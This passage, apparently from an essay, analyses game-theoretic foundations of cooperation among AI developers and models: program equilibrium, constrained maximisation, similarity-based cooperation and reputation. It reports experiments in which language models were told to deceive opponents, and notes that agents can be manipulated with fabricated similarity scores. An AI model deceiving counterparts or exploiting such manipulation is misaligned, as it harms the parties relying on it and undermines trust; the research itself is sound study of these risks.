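3*qc* + 5(1 − *q*)*c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*².

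This equals 1 + 4*e* when B always defects (*q* = 0) and 3 when B always cooperates (*q* = 1). The slope falls steadily as *q* rises, so B does best by always cooperating only if the slope is not negative at *q* = 1. The slope at that point is (3 − 5*e*) − 2(1 − *e*) = 1 − 3*e*, so cooperation is stable only if *e* is at most 1/3.

When B defects occasionally, each defection gains it 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. A's program responds by defecting more often, but only in the proportion 1 − *e* of cases where it looks at B's program. Each of A's defections lowers B's payoff by 3. Occasional defection is therefore unprofitable if 3(1 − *e*) is at least 2, which again means that *e* is at most 1/3. If *e* were 40%, B would do best by defecting one time in six, for an average of about 3.02. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld allows *e* up to 2/3, because a lone defector there gets 4 instead of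 5 and so gains only 1.

Players can stay well below the limit if they have enough computing time. Reducing *e* from 5% to 1% raises the average number of simulations from 19 to 99.

Oesterheld showed in the same note that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, so two players don't have to agree on a method. The copy-checker defects against both. This is good evidence that the two methods are robust in a way the copy-checker is not, although Oesterheld told Filan that researchers still lack a formal definition of this kind of robustness.

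Both programs also cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, so they score 3 when they could have scored 5 by defecting. If such opponents are common, a player may prefer a program that defects against them. Barasz and colleagues designed a version of their program that cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This version needs a slight adjustment to work with Oesterheld's program, which sometimes cooperates even with a defector.

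With three or more players, the simulations can multiply without end. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − *e*, it starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average, which is more than one when *e* is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, so that the simulated programs stop together. They prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this type cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's copy-checking methods can. It can also be difficult to work out whom to punish, because if A sees B defect in a simulation, B may only be responding to an earlier defection by C.

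### Good and bad stable outcomes

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved that conditional commitments in any two-player game can support any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without making one. The four called this result the *commitment folk theorem*, after an older "folk theorem" about repeated games that game theorists knew informally before anyone published it. Tennenholtz had already proved a similar result for program games.

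In the running example, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, and the other player can limit it to 1 by defecting too. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, but so is mutual defection. If B submits a program that always defects, A cannot get more than 1 with any program, so A may as well submit the same one.

Very unequal outcomes can also be stable. Suppose B's program cooperates 40% of the time if A submits a particular program, and always defects otherwise. That program always cooperates with B's program and defects against any other. If A submits it, A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 4.2. A has given up all of its freedom to defect and B less than half, but A would get at most 1 by refusing. Readable commitments make a fair mutual renunciation possible, but the parties still have to settle on it, and they can use the same programs to make threats.

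These results assume that the parties know each other's payoffs. In practice, a state may not know how strong its rival is, and a developer may not know how close its rival is to a breakthrough. If both sides shared this information, they might find a deal that each prefers to racing. But if one side shares first, the other may exploit what it learns. Giving up secrecy is therefore also a renunciation, and it presents the same problem as the others.

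Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the theory to this situation in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their players can commit to revealing private information only if the other's commitment meets certain conditions, such as revealing its own information in return. The paper gives conditions under which the players can reach an outcome that is efficient given their combined information, without a mediator. It also constructs programs that achieve this in approximate equilibrium. The model solves the problem of who discloses first, but it assumes that all disclosures are true, so lying would have to be prevented by some other method.

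### Language models reading each other's programs

Language models can now read and write programs well enough for researchers to try some of this out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict a program's behavior from its source code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They removed comments and revealing names from some versions of the code to check that the models weren't relying on them. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly about 88% of the time on the original code and 84% of the time when meaningless strings had replaced nearly all the names. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

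A rough calculation suggests that this could be accurate enough for the running example. Suppose A's program cooperates if it judges B's program to be cooperative, and it judges correctly with probability *a*. If B submits a program that really cooperates, B gets 3*a* on average. If B submits a disguised defector, B gets 5(1 − *a*) + *a* = 5 − 4*a*. B does better by being honest if *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, B gets 2.64 by being honest and 1.48 by cheating.

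But B chooses which program to submit. The programmers who wrote the library were not trying to fool a reader, whereas a defector would look for a program that A misreads. A therefore needs to be accurate on the most misleading program B can find, and its accuracy there may be far below 88%. A's task is also harder than the test, because A has to know how B's program will treat A's own program, whose behaviour may in turn depend on B's.

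Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's current code while playing. After every match, the models saw the other side's program and wrote a new one. The researchers ran ten matches this way and repeated the whole series ten times. They told some models only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponent where it helped.

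All three types scored highest against the cooperative type, which the others exploited only moderately. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, but they didn't score much better than those opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which types that score above average become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was one of deceptive models. In the other game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the models told only to maximise their score took over.

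These results are weaker evidence for conditional commitment than they first appear. The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first match, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models switched to simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's last move. Since every match had ten rounds, a program could retaliate without understanding the other's code. It remains unclear whether the models would have cooperated in a single round based on the code alone.

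In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read its partner's program, write a program in reply, and improve it using scores and error messages from trial runs. The models found the best joint outcome almost immediately in three simple games, including one in which a mismatch could lose each player 30 points and the best outcome gave each player 11. Results were much less stable on a harder task, in which two players must collect food together on a grid, and performance dropped in the later stages.

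The experiments show that a model can sometimes understand another program well enough to fit in with it, which conditional commitment requires. They don't test whether a commitment would hold against temptation, because nobody had a reason to defect. The two players always received the same payoff in the simple games, and Lin and colleagues had made the food task fully cooperative. The finished programs also didn't read each other; only the model that wrote each program had seen the partner's code. Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models may well read code better, but they may also be better at writing code that misleads.

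### Who makes sure that the submitted program runs?

The main objection to program equilibrium is that it assumes away the original problem. In a program game, someone collects the programs, gives each one the other's true source code, runs them, and makes sure their choices take effect. If B can show one program and run another, the source code it shows is only a statement of its intentions. B can then show a copy-checker, run a defector, and get 5 while A gets 0.

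The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems illustrates this with two robots that play by pressing buttons. Even if each robot can read the other's code, that code may not determine which button the other robot presses. The agenda calls this a "credibility gap". Oesterheld's own example in the interview with Filan has the same gap. A charity could publish the code that decides where its money goes, but other donors would need to know that the charity uses it. On this view, program equilibrium still needs something in the role of Hobbes's sovereign, to guarantee that each party acts on the code it has published.

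The best reply is that someone does have to do this job, but the job, like the third party's in a fair exchange, requires no power to punish. Whoever does it only has to confirm, before anyone acts, that the program B showed is the one in control. Two rivals who would never accept each other as judges might still be able to inspect each other's machines. The conditional program itself withholds cooperation from a party that fails the check.

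The check doesn't have to be perfect, just as the weapons inspector who never raised a false alarm could miss 40% of hidden weapons and still be adequate. With the running example's payoffs, B does better by being honest if an inspector who never raises false alarms has more than a 50% chance of detecting a substituted program early enough for A's program to defect. The required probability rises with the temptation to defect. If undetected defection were worth 100 to B instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to be above about 98%. A developer that expected to gain an unassailable lead could easily be that tempted.

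The reply is also more convincing for programs than for organisations. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. They acknowledge that the statement adds no means of enforcement and only triggers policies both institutions already have. But a board can change those policies after the inspection. A developer could instead let a program make one narrow decision, such as whether a training run may continue. The commitment would then be as credible as the evidence that the developer cannot override the program.

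## Cooperative dispositions that others can recognise

Suppose B can defect, has no program acting for it, and will face no penalty for defecting. A might still rely on B because of B's character, as people do when they leave their keys with a neighbour they think honest. It is harder to explain why a party that cares only about its own payoffs would have a trustworthy character, and how others could tell that it did.

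### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes gave the sceptical view to a character he called the Foole, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The Foole agrees that people make covenants and that breaking one is unjust. But he asks why injustice should be against reason when it benefits the cheat, especially when the cheat gains so much that he no longer has to fear anyone's power. In the running example, A has already cooperated, B can take 5 instead of 3, and A can do nothing about it afterwards.

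Hobbes answered that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee. Someone who does something likely to destroy him has acted unreasonably, even if luck saves him. In a state of war, nobody survives without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him, so allies will accept him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on their mistakes. Hobbes also thought that a rebel could not reasonably expect to seize a throne, and that if he did, his success would teach others to do the same to him.

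Most of this reply depends on a later penalty, exclusion from the alliance. It is weak against a Foole who cheats once, with good odds of success, for a prize that makes allies unnecessary. But Hobbes's allies also judge what a newcomer is disposed to do before he has done anything to them. Hobbes distinguished a just man, who takes care to act justly, from a merely "guiltless" one, who may have the same record but have kept his covenants out of fear or for advantage. If fear and advantage no longer give B a reason to keep the covenant, A needs him to be a just man, and Hobbes thought the courage this takes was "rarely found".

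### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even a person with no concern for others would be better off becoming something like Hobbes's just man.

1. A rational person tries to get as much as possible of whatever they want, and may want nothing for anyone else.
2. People who do this one choice at a time, whom Gauthier calls straightforward maximisers, both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.
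3. A person can instead be a constrained maximiser. She does her part in a joint plan if the plan is fair and she expects to do better by it than if everyone acted separately. She defects against people she expects to defect.
4. Other people can tell the two kinds apart, imperfectly but better than by guessing. Gauthier calls such people "translucent".
5. Constrained maximisers therefore get cooperation that straightforward maximisers don't, and end up better off. So it is rational to be one.
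6. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Whether constrained maximisers really end up better off depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser takes one of them in, and *r* the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Everyone else who meets gets 1. Compared with this, two constrained maximisers who cooperate gain 2 each, while a successful cheat gains 4 and his victim loses 1. The average payoffs are

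constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4*rq*.

The constrained maximiser does better if 2*rp* is greater than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*.

On Gauthier's scale from 0 to 1, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which doesn't change the condition. *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q* if half the population are constrained maximisers, 6.5 times if one in ten are, and 51.5 times if one in a hundred are.

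Suppose everyone judges strangers correctly with the same probability *a*, independently of each other. Then *p* is *a*² and *q* is 1 − *a*. For constrained maximisers to do better, *a* must be at least about 77% when they are half the population, 88% when they are a tenth, and 98% when they are a hundredth. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, *p* can't exceed *q*, and constrained maximisers always do worse.

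Choosing a disposition is therefore rather like a stag hunt, provided *p* is more than twice *q*. If *p* is three times *q*, becoming a constrained maximiser is advantageous only when more than a third of the others already are. This is a problem for Gauthier because he wants constrained maximisation to be rational for people who start out among straightforward maximisers.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, made a related criticism. He first improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximiser misjudges another and defects against her. With the running payoffs this helps Gauthier, because the two then get 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, instead of the 1 each in the calculation above. But Franssen argued that the reasoning may suit only a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers and can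 therefore take *r* as given. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on their choices, and a population with no constrained maximisers is also a stable outcome.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes Gauthier's case look strong. A selfish traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces offers to take him to town if he will pay $1,000 on arrival. The traveller knows that once he is in town he will have no reason to pay, so when he says "yes" the driver sees that he is lying and leaves him to die. The driver would have rescued a traveller who really would pay. This is Hume's story of the two farmers, except that whoever helps first can tell whether the other will return the help.

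Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver may only need to be fairly good at reading faces. If the traveller values his life at $1,000,000, being the kind of person who pays is worth it as long as it raises his chance of rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points.

But can a selfish person simply become the kind who pays? In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning and yours to keep whether or not you drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

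You would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day to get a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon, whether you get the money will already be settled, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. Kavka concluded that intentions are "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act", and that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like.

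If Kavka is right, B cannot intend to cooperate merely because the intention would be profitable. A then has no intention to recognise, which is a problem for an early step in Gauthier's argument. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* likewise argues that an ordinary person cannot win the prize, and names Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. In later work, Gauthier answered that one should compare the whole plan with what would have happened without it. A million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, so the plan is worth carrying out. In the running example, B should compare the 3 it gets by keeping its word with the 1 it would have got if A had never trusted it. His critics say that B should compare the 3 with the 5 it would get by breaking its word, because B can still choose between those two payoffs.

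Most people find it easier to imagine paying the driver than drinking the toxin, probably because they would feel they had wronged the driver by not paying, whereas the billionaire doesn't care whether anyone drinks. Kavka similarly allows that a person who took pride in never breaking a promise to himself might win the million. If cheating A would make B feel worse by more than 2, B's conscience works like a large enough hostage that B cannot take back. But Gauthier wanted his argument to work for people without a conscience.

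### Can a rational disposition require an irrational act?

Parfit objected to the last step of Gauthier's argument, that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. In an example he took from Schelling, an armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does while drugged is still irrational. Also, if people can choose their dispositions, they can change them later. B could become a constrained maximiser until A has cooperated and then change back, and if B foresees this, B was never really constrained.

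The game theorist Ken Binmore objected more sweepingly that Gauthier's view contradicts the logic of game theory. Some theorists take payoffs to represent what a player would choose, perhaps even in the game itself. On that reading, a player who takes 3 when 5 is available did not prefer the 5, so rational cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction in terms. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that payoffs can instead represent what a player would choose when nobody else is involved. Payoffs defined this way place no formal limit on what the player does in a game, so whether cooperation is rational has to be argued separately. This reply seems right, but it only shows that Gauthier's view is coherent.

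Sugden also gives a reason to take the view seriously. Two footballers on the same team must each go left or right without talking. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, 11% if both go right, and none otherwise. "Right" is obviously correct, yet a player who asks only what he should do, given what the other will do, has no decisive reason to choose it, because the other is reasoning in the same way. They need to ask what *we* should do. Sugden treats constrained maximisation as a version of this "team reasoning", but the footballers, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, have no reason to cheat once they have settled on "right".

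*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a theory on which paying the driver is rational in its own right. On this theory, an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or models that procedure. The Alignment Forum's entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* applies this to the traveller. While he talks to the driver, he predicts what he will do in town, and his face shows the prediction. If his procedure produces "pay" in town, it also produces "pay" in the earlier prediction, so he can truthfully say he will pay.

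A critic and a defender disagree about whether to assess the single act or the procedure behind it. The critic is right that a traveller who has reached town can walk away $1,000 richer, and the defender is right that travellers who reason this way rarely reach town. The dispute matters less to A, who needs to predict B's conduct but doesn't need to endorse it. A should worry that B might be clever enough to follow the critic's argument at the last moment.

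### Emotions and mimics

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gave a different account of how seemingly selfish creatures could come to have reliable dispositions. In his view, emotions rather than reasoning make people honest. Guilt and sympathy make cheating unpleasant, and they show in blushes, tones of voice and small facial movements that are hard to control. If anyone could blush at will, a blush would be no evidence of a conscience. Because these signs are hard to fake, people with a conscience can find each other and cooperate, which may explain why such emotions survived despite their disadvantages.

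Cheats who can imitate the signals would do even better, so Frank expected honest people and mimics to coexist. The running payoffs show why. Suppose an honest person can be sure of finding an honest partner by examining people carefully, but doing so reduces her payoff from 3 to 2.7. If she doesn't check, she gets an average of 3 times the share of honest people in the population. Once that share is above 90%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and mimics do well against honest people who don't check. When it drops below 90%, honest people start checking again and mimics can pair only with each other. The population settles at about 90% honest, but only if careful checking continues to work. If mimics become impossible to detect, honest people can no longer pick out honest partners, and cheats do better whatever the share of honest people.

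Mimicry is also the main limit on Gauthier's argument, because the benefit of a cooperative disposition comes from *p* being well above *q*, and better mimicry raises *q*. A company has no face to read, and it can replace the executives whose characters its rivals had learned to trust. A language model can produce whatever words an honest party would use, so its words are poor evidence of its disposition unless someone can also inspect its neural network.

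### Cooperation between similar agents

Similar agents may be able to cooperate without any disposition to keep agreements. In what philosophers call the twin prisoner's dilemma, A plays once against an exact copy of itself that has the same information, and neither can see or affect the other. The copy will almost certainly make the same choice as A.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. A's choice has no effect on the copy, so the usual argument for defecting applies. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. A should expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate. A should also cooperate under functional decision theory, because both choices are outputs of one procedure. Causal decision theorists object that A would have got 2 more by defecting against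 the same cooperating copy, to which evidential decision theorists reply that agents who follow causal decision theory predictably get 1.

Nobody in this example has promised anything, and A doesn't have to trust its copy to resist temptation. A needs only a correlation between the two choices. The correlation stops helping once one party has seen what the other did, because its own choice is then no longer evidence about the other's. An evidential decision theorist who has reached town therefore has no more reason to pay the driver than a causal one. Similarity isn't sufficient either, since two identical causal decision theorists reliably defect against each other.

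Exact copies are rare, so it matters how similar two agents have to be to cooperate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied agents that see much less than each other's source code. Each player submits a policy for its agent, and each agent sees only a single number showing roughly how different the two policies are. In their simplest example, a policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the true difference between the thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

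If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9. A's agent now defects 20% of the time, and B's agent defects 10% of the time because the two policies differ by 0.1. In the example's version of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, so A's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. With the running payoffs, a lone defector gets 5, so A's average would rise to 3.08 and full cooperation would not be stable. With these policies, the two agents could then sustain cooperation at most two-thirds of the time each, for an average payoff of about 2.56.

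This approach avoids the dispute between decision theories, because the players who choose the policies affect what the other agent sees. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, the approach can support the same outcomes as full access to source code. Under some further conditions, including that copies count as most similar, the best stable outcome is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Readable programs, by contrast, can also support very lopsided bargains. The proof covers symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, which isn't quite true of the running example.

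They also tried to train neural networks to cooperate in this way, in a more complex dilemma where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. Networks that learned only to do well against each other ended up at mutual defection in essentially all of 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average score was about −2.8. These networks cooperated almost fully after that first stage, but quickly became less cooperative once they began learning against each other.

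Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave a more direct account of partial similarity in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* A player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability *b*, and otherwise not to change. At *b* = 0 this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 the players choose the best outcome they can reach by acting alike. In the dilemma they studied, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2. With the running payoffs, cooperation requires *b* to be at least 2/3, because an occasional defection gains 2 but the player expects, with probability *b*, a matching defection that costs 3. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues offer this account as a description of how language models reason, and acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would still defect at any *b*.

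Similarity also has to be measured, and a false measurement can mislead a player into cooperating, just as a false promise can. Most of the nine language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that they were very similar to the other player, and some did so even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses. Models also tended to rate each other as very similar after reading each other's reasoning, including on a hard exam where their answers often differed. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use made-up scores to manipulate deployed agents.

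## Repeated dealings and reputation

A's last possible reason to rely on B is that B can be punished for a breach even without an outside enforcer. B keeps its agreement because A, or others who hear of a breach, would otherwise stop cooperating with it. B doesn't need a conscience, a readable program or any likeness to A. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, stated the general rule that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing.

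### How much the future has to matter

Suppose A and B play the running example round after round with no known end, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Let *w* be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to B now. This value is below 1 if B is impatient or if the dealings might end first. If B is perfectly patient but each round has a 10% chance of being the last, *w* is 0.9.

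If B always cooperates, it gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). If B defects now, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by 1 − *w* shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

B gains 2 once by cheating and then loses 2 in every later round, so to deter cheating, the later rounds together must matter to B at least as much as the present one.

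Meeting this condition makes cooperation stable, but constant defection by both parties is stable too, so A still needs a reason to begin cooperating, though it may not need a strong one. If *w* is 0.9 and B always defects, A loses 1 by cooperating in the first round and nothing after that. If B follows the same policy as A, A gets a total of 30, compared with 14 from defecting. A should therefore begin by cooperating if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that B follows the same policy.

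### Slow and mistaken detection

The calculation assumes that A learns of a defection before the next round. A farmer notices at once if his neighbour stays at home, but a state may not notice a hidden weapon for years. If A takes *k* rounds to notice, B gets 5 in each of them and 1 afterwards. The condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.84 when *k* = 4 and about 0.94 when *k* = 12.

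In other words, what happens on the day of discovery must matter to B at least half as much as what happens today. If a round is a month and *w* is 0.9, an inspector has six months to find a breach, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh 0.48. Even an inspector who is certain to find it in the eighth month doesn't deter B. Faster inspection can therefore make up for impatience, or for doubt about how long the relationship will last. Meeting more often doesn't help if inspections still take as long.

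Detection can also be wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that secretly agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No court will enforce such an agreement, and a firm that sees the price fall can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. The cartel can still survive if the firms cooperate while the price stays above some threshold and compete for a period whenever it drops below.

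In the running example, suppose *w* is 0.9 and both parties see an alarm that goes off 60% of the time when one of them has defected and 5% of the time when neither has. After an alarm, both defect for three rounds and then go back to cooperating. Three rounds is the shortest punishment that deters cheating here. With it, the parties' weighted average payoff is 2.78 per round, compared with 3 if there were no false alarms. If they defected for good after the first alarm, they would average 2.38.

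Neither party ever cheats in this arrangement, so every alarm is false, and both can work this out. They still have to retaliate, because if they forgave alarms they believed were false, each could cheat and expect to be forgiven. Two developers who relied on ambiguous signs of a secret training run would likewise need to accept some retaliation against innocent conduct, and would do better to agree in advance how long it should last.

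### A known last round

When both parties know which round is the last, cooperation unravels from the end, as it did when the parties divided the dilemma into 100 steps. But in experiments, people often cooperate for a good while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player can make such cooperation rational.

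Suppose B thinks there is a small chance *q* that A is committed to tit for tat, always copying B's previous move, and that otherwise A is self-interested. If A ever defects after B has cooperated, B knows that A is self-interested, and by the argument from the last round both defect in every remaining round. A self-interested A therefore has a reason to imitate tit for tat, and B has a reason to cooperate whether A is committed to tit for tat or only imitating it.

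B can test A at little risk by cooperating until A defects and defecting from then on. With *n* rounds left, B gets 3*n* if A really plays tit for tat. If A is self-interested, B gets at least *n* − 1, because A can defect against a cooperating B only once. B would get at most *n* + 4 by defecting from now on. Testing A is therefore better if 2*qn* is greater than 5 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that A plays tit for tat. If *q* is 1%, this condition holds when at least 250 rounds remain.

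Kreps and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The bound depends on *q* and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. With the running payoffs and *q* at 1%, it allows defection only in the last 603 rounds, provided the players are in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. This guarantees cooperation in about 94% of the rounds of a 10,000-round game, but in none of a 100-round game. They add that the bound is loose, so cooperation may last longer.

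Even if B knows that A is self-interested, A will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of deceiving B, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. B will then act as if deceived, because B also does better that way.

However, Kreps and colleagues found that doubt about whether a player has the payoffs of a stag hunter, who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, can sustain cooperation only if each side has that doubt about the other. Suppose B thinks A may be a stag hunter, but everyone knows that B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. B will defect in the last round, so even a stag hunter would defect against it, and cooperation unravels as before. Even when the doubt is mutual, cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes, since each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. A developer known to want to race could not rely on its rival's sincerity alone to sustain a slowdown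 with a fixed end date.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that even a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. The theory has some experimental support. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well.

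### When others carry the news

Two parties who rarely meet have little to lose by cheating each other. But if others hear about it, a cheat may lose its dealings with all of them. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) begins with a community of traders who change partners but know how everyone behaved in the previous round. A trader who breaks the rules must cooperate in the next round while the new partner defects, and then starts again with a clean record. With the payoffs from the running example, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, when it gets 0 instead of 3. The arrangement is stable if *w* is at least 2/3, even if no two traders ever meet twice.

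Traders need to know whom to punish. If no two traders meet again and no one can find out how a partner behaved before, everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues showed how a judge with no power to seize property or imprison anyone can solve this problem.

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and neither has a judgment outstanding, they deal honestly.
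3. A trader whose partner cheats can then pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages.
4. The cheat may refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and nobody will deal honestly with the cheat again until the debt is settled.

Traders must benefit from each step. The damages must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and to repay the victim for complaining, but not so high that the cheat would rather leave the market than pay. Traders might also try to save the fee by leaving the checking to others. The judge therefore hears complaints only from those who asked beforehand, so a trader who doesn't ask can expect the partner to cheat.

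This can work almost as well as full information. Suppose the fee is 0.2 per round, a tenth of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, complaining costs the victim at most 2, and no value is lost when damages are paid. Then *w* needs to be only about 0.53.

The judge could also be dishonest. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless a trader pays a bribe. If traders expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay again, they refuse, and the judge gets no bribe and loses their fees. A trader with a real debt who bribes the judge to hide it is harder to deter, because both gain from the bribe. An inspector of AI developers might face the same temptation.

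The model's historical example was the Champagne fairs, a cycle of markets in what is now north-eastern France that dominated European trade in the thirteenth century. Milgrom and colleagues presented the fairs as a place where private judges supported trade between strangers without a state to enforce contracts. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne appointed the fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. Towns and the Church also ran public courts there.

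The logic of the model survives this criticism, but its best-known example was a market with an outside enforcer. We may learn more from how the fairs dealt with debtors who had gone home, where the wardens could not seize them. The wardens wrote to the debtor's city and, after at least three letters, could threaten to ban its merchants from the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie warn against exaggerating how well this worked. The authorities in London put the wardens off for seven years, and those in Florence for four. Such delays weaken deterrence just as slow detection does, because a cheat gives little weight to a penalty seven years away.

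*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can, in principle, sustain cooperation without any records, even if each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting against everyone they meet. Their partners do the same, and the defection spreads until it reaches the person who began it. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, says such "contagion" can support cooperation in large groups, where people know little about each other's past, while small groups can exclude the offender. But an accidental defection spreads in the same way as a deliberate one, and Milgrom and colleagues call the arrangement "brittle". Kandori also showed that if each member carries a label that is updated according to fixed rules, the community can reach any outcome that benefits everyone. A group of states or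 developers would be wise to keep such records, since with only a handful of members contagion would quickly end all cooperation.

### When retaliation stops being a threat

All of these arrangements require that a defector still has something to lose. If B can defect once and leave A unable to retaliate, as a developer with a decisive lead in AI might, B may get 5 in every later round too, and no value of *w* will make it prefer 3. Patience then strengthens B's reason to defect, because a patient party puts more value on permanent victory.

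A small gain from cheating can undermine cooperation if everyone expects it to grow. With *w* at 0.9, B would lose 18 if all future cooperation ended, so B will not cheat for a gain of 2. Suppose the gain rises by 25% each round while the benefit of cooperating stays the same. After ten rounds the gain is about 18.6, and B will cheat. If both parties can foresee this, that round becomes a known last round and cooperation may never begin. Raising the benefit of cooperation at the same rate would avoid the problem, and doubt about when the gain becomes large enough would reduce it.

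Retaliation may also hurt the party that carries it out. After B defects, A is supposed to defect permanently, which leaves A with 1 per round when it could have 3. B can apologise and propose a fresh start, which would benefit both. But if B expects A to agree every time, B has no reason not to cheat. Milgrom and colleagues point out that traders face a similar problem with boycotts, because a trader who expects to profit from dealing with the cheat will be reluctant to refuse.

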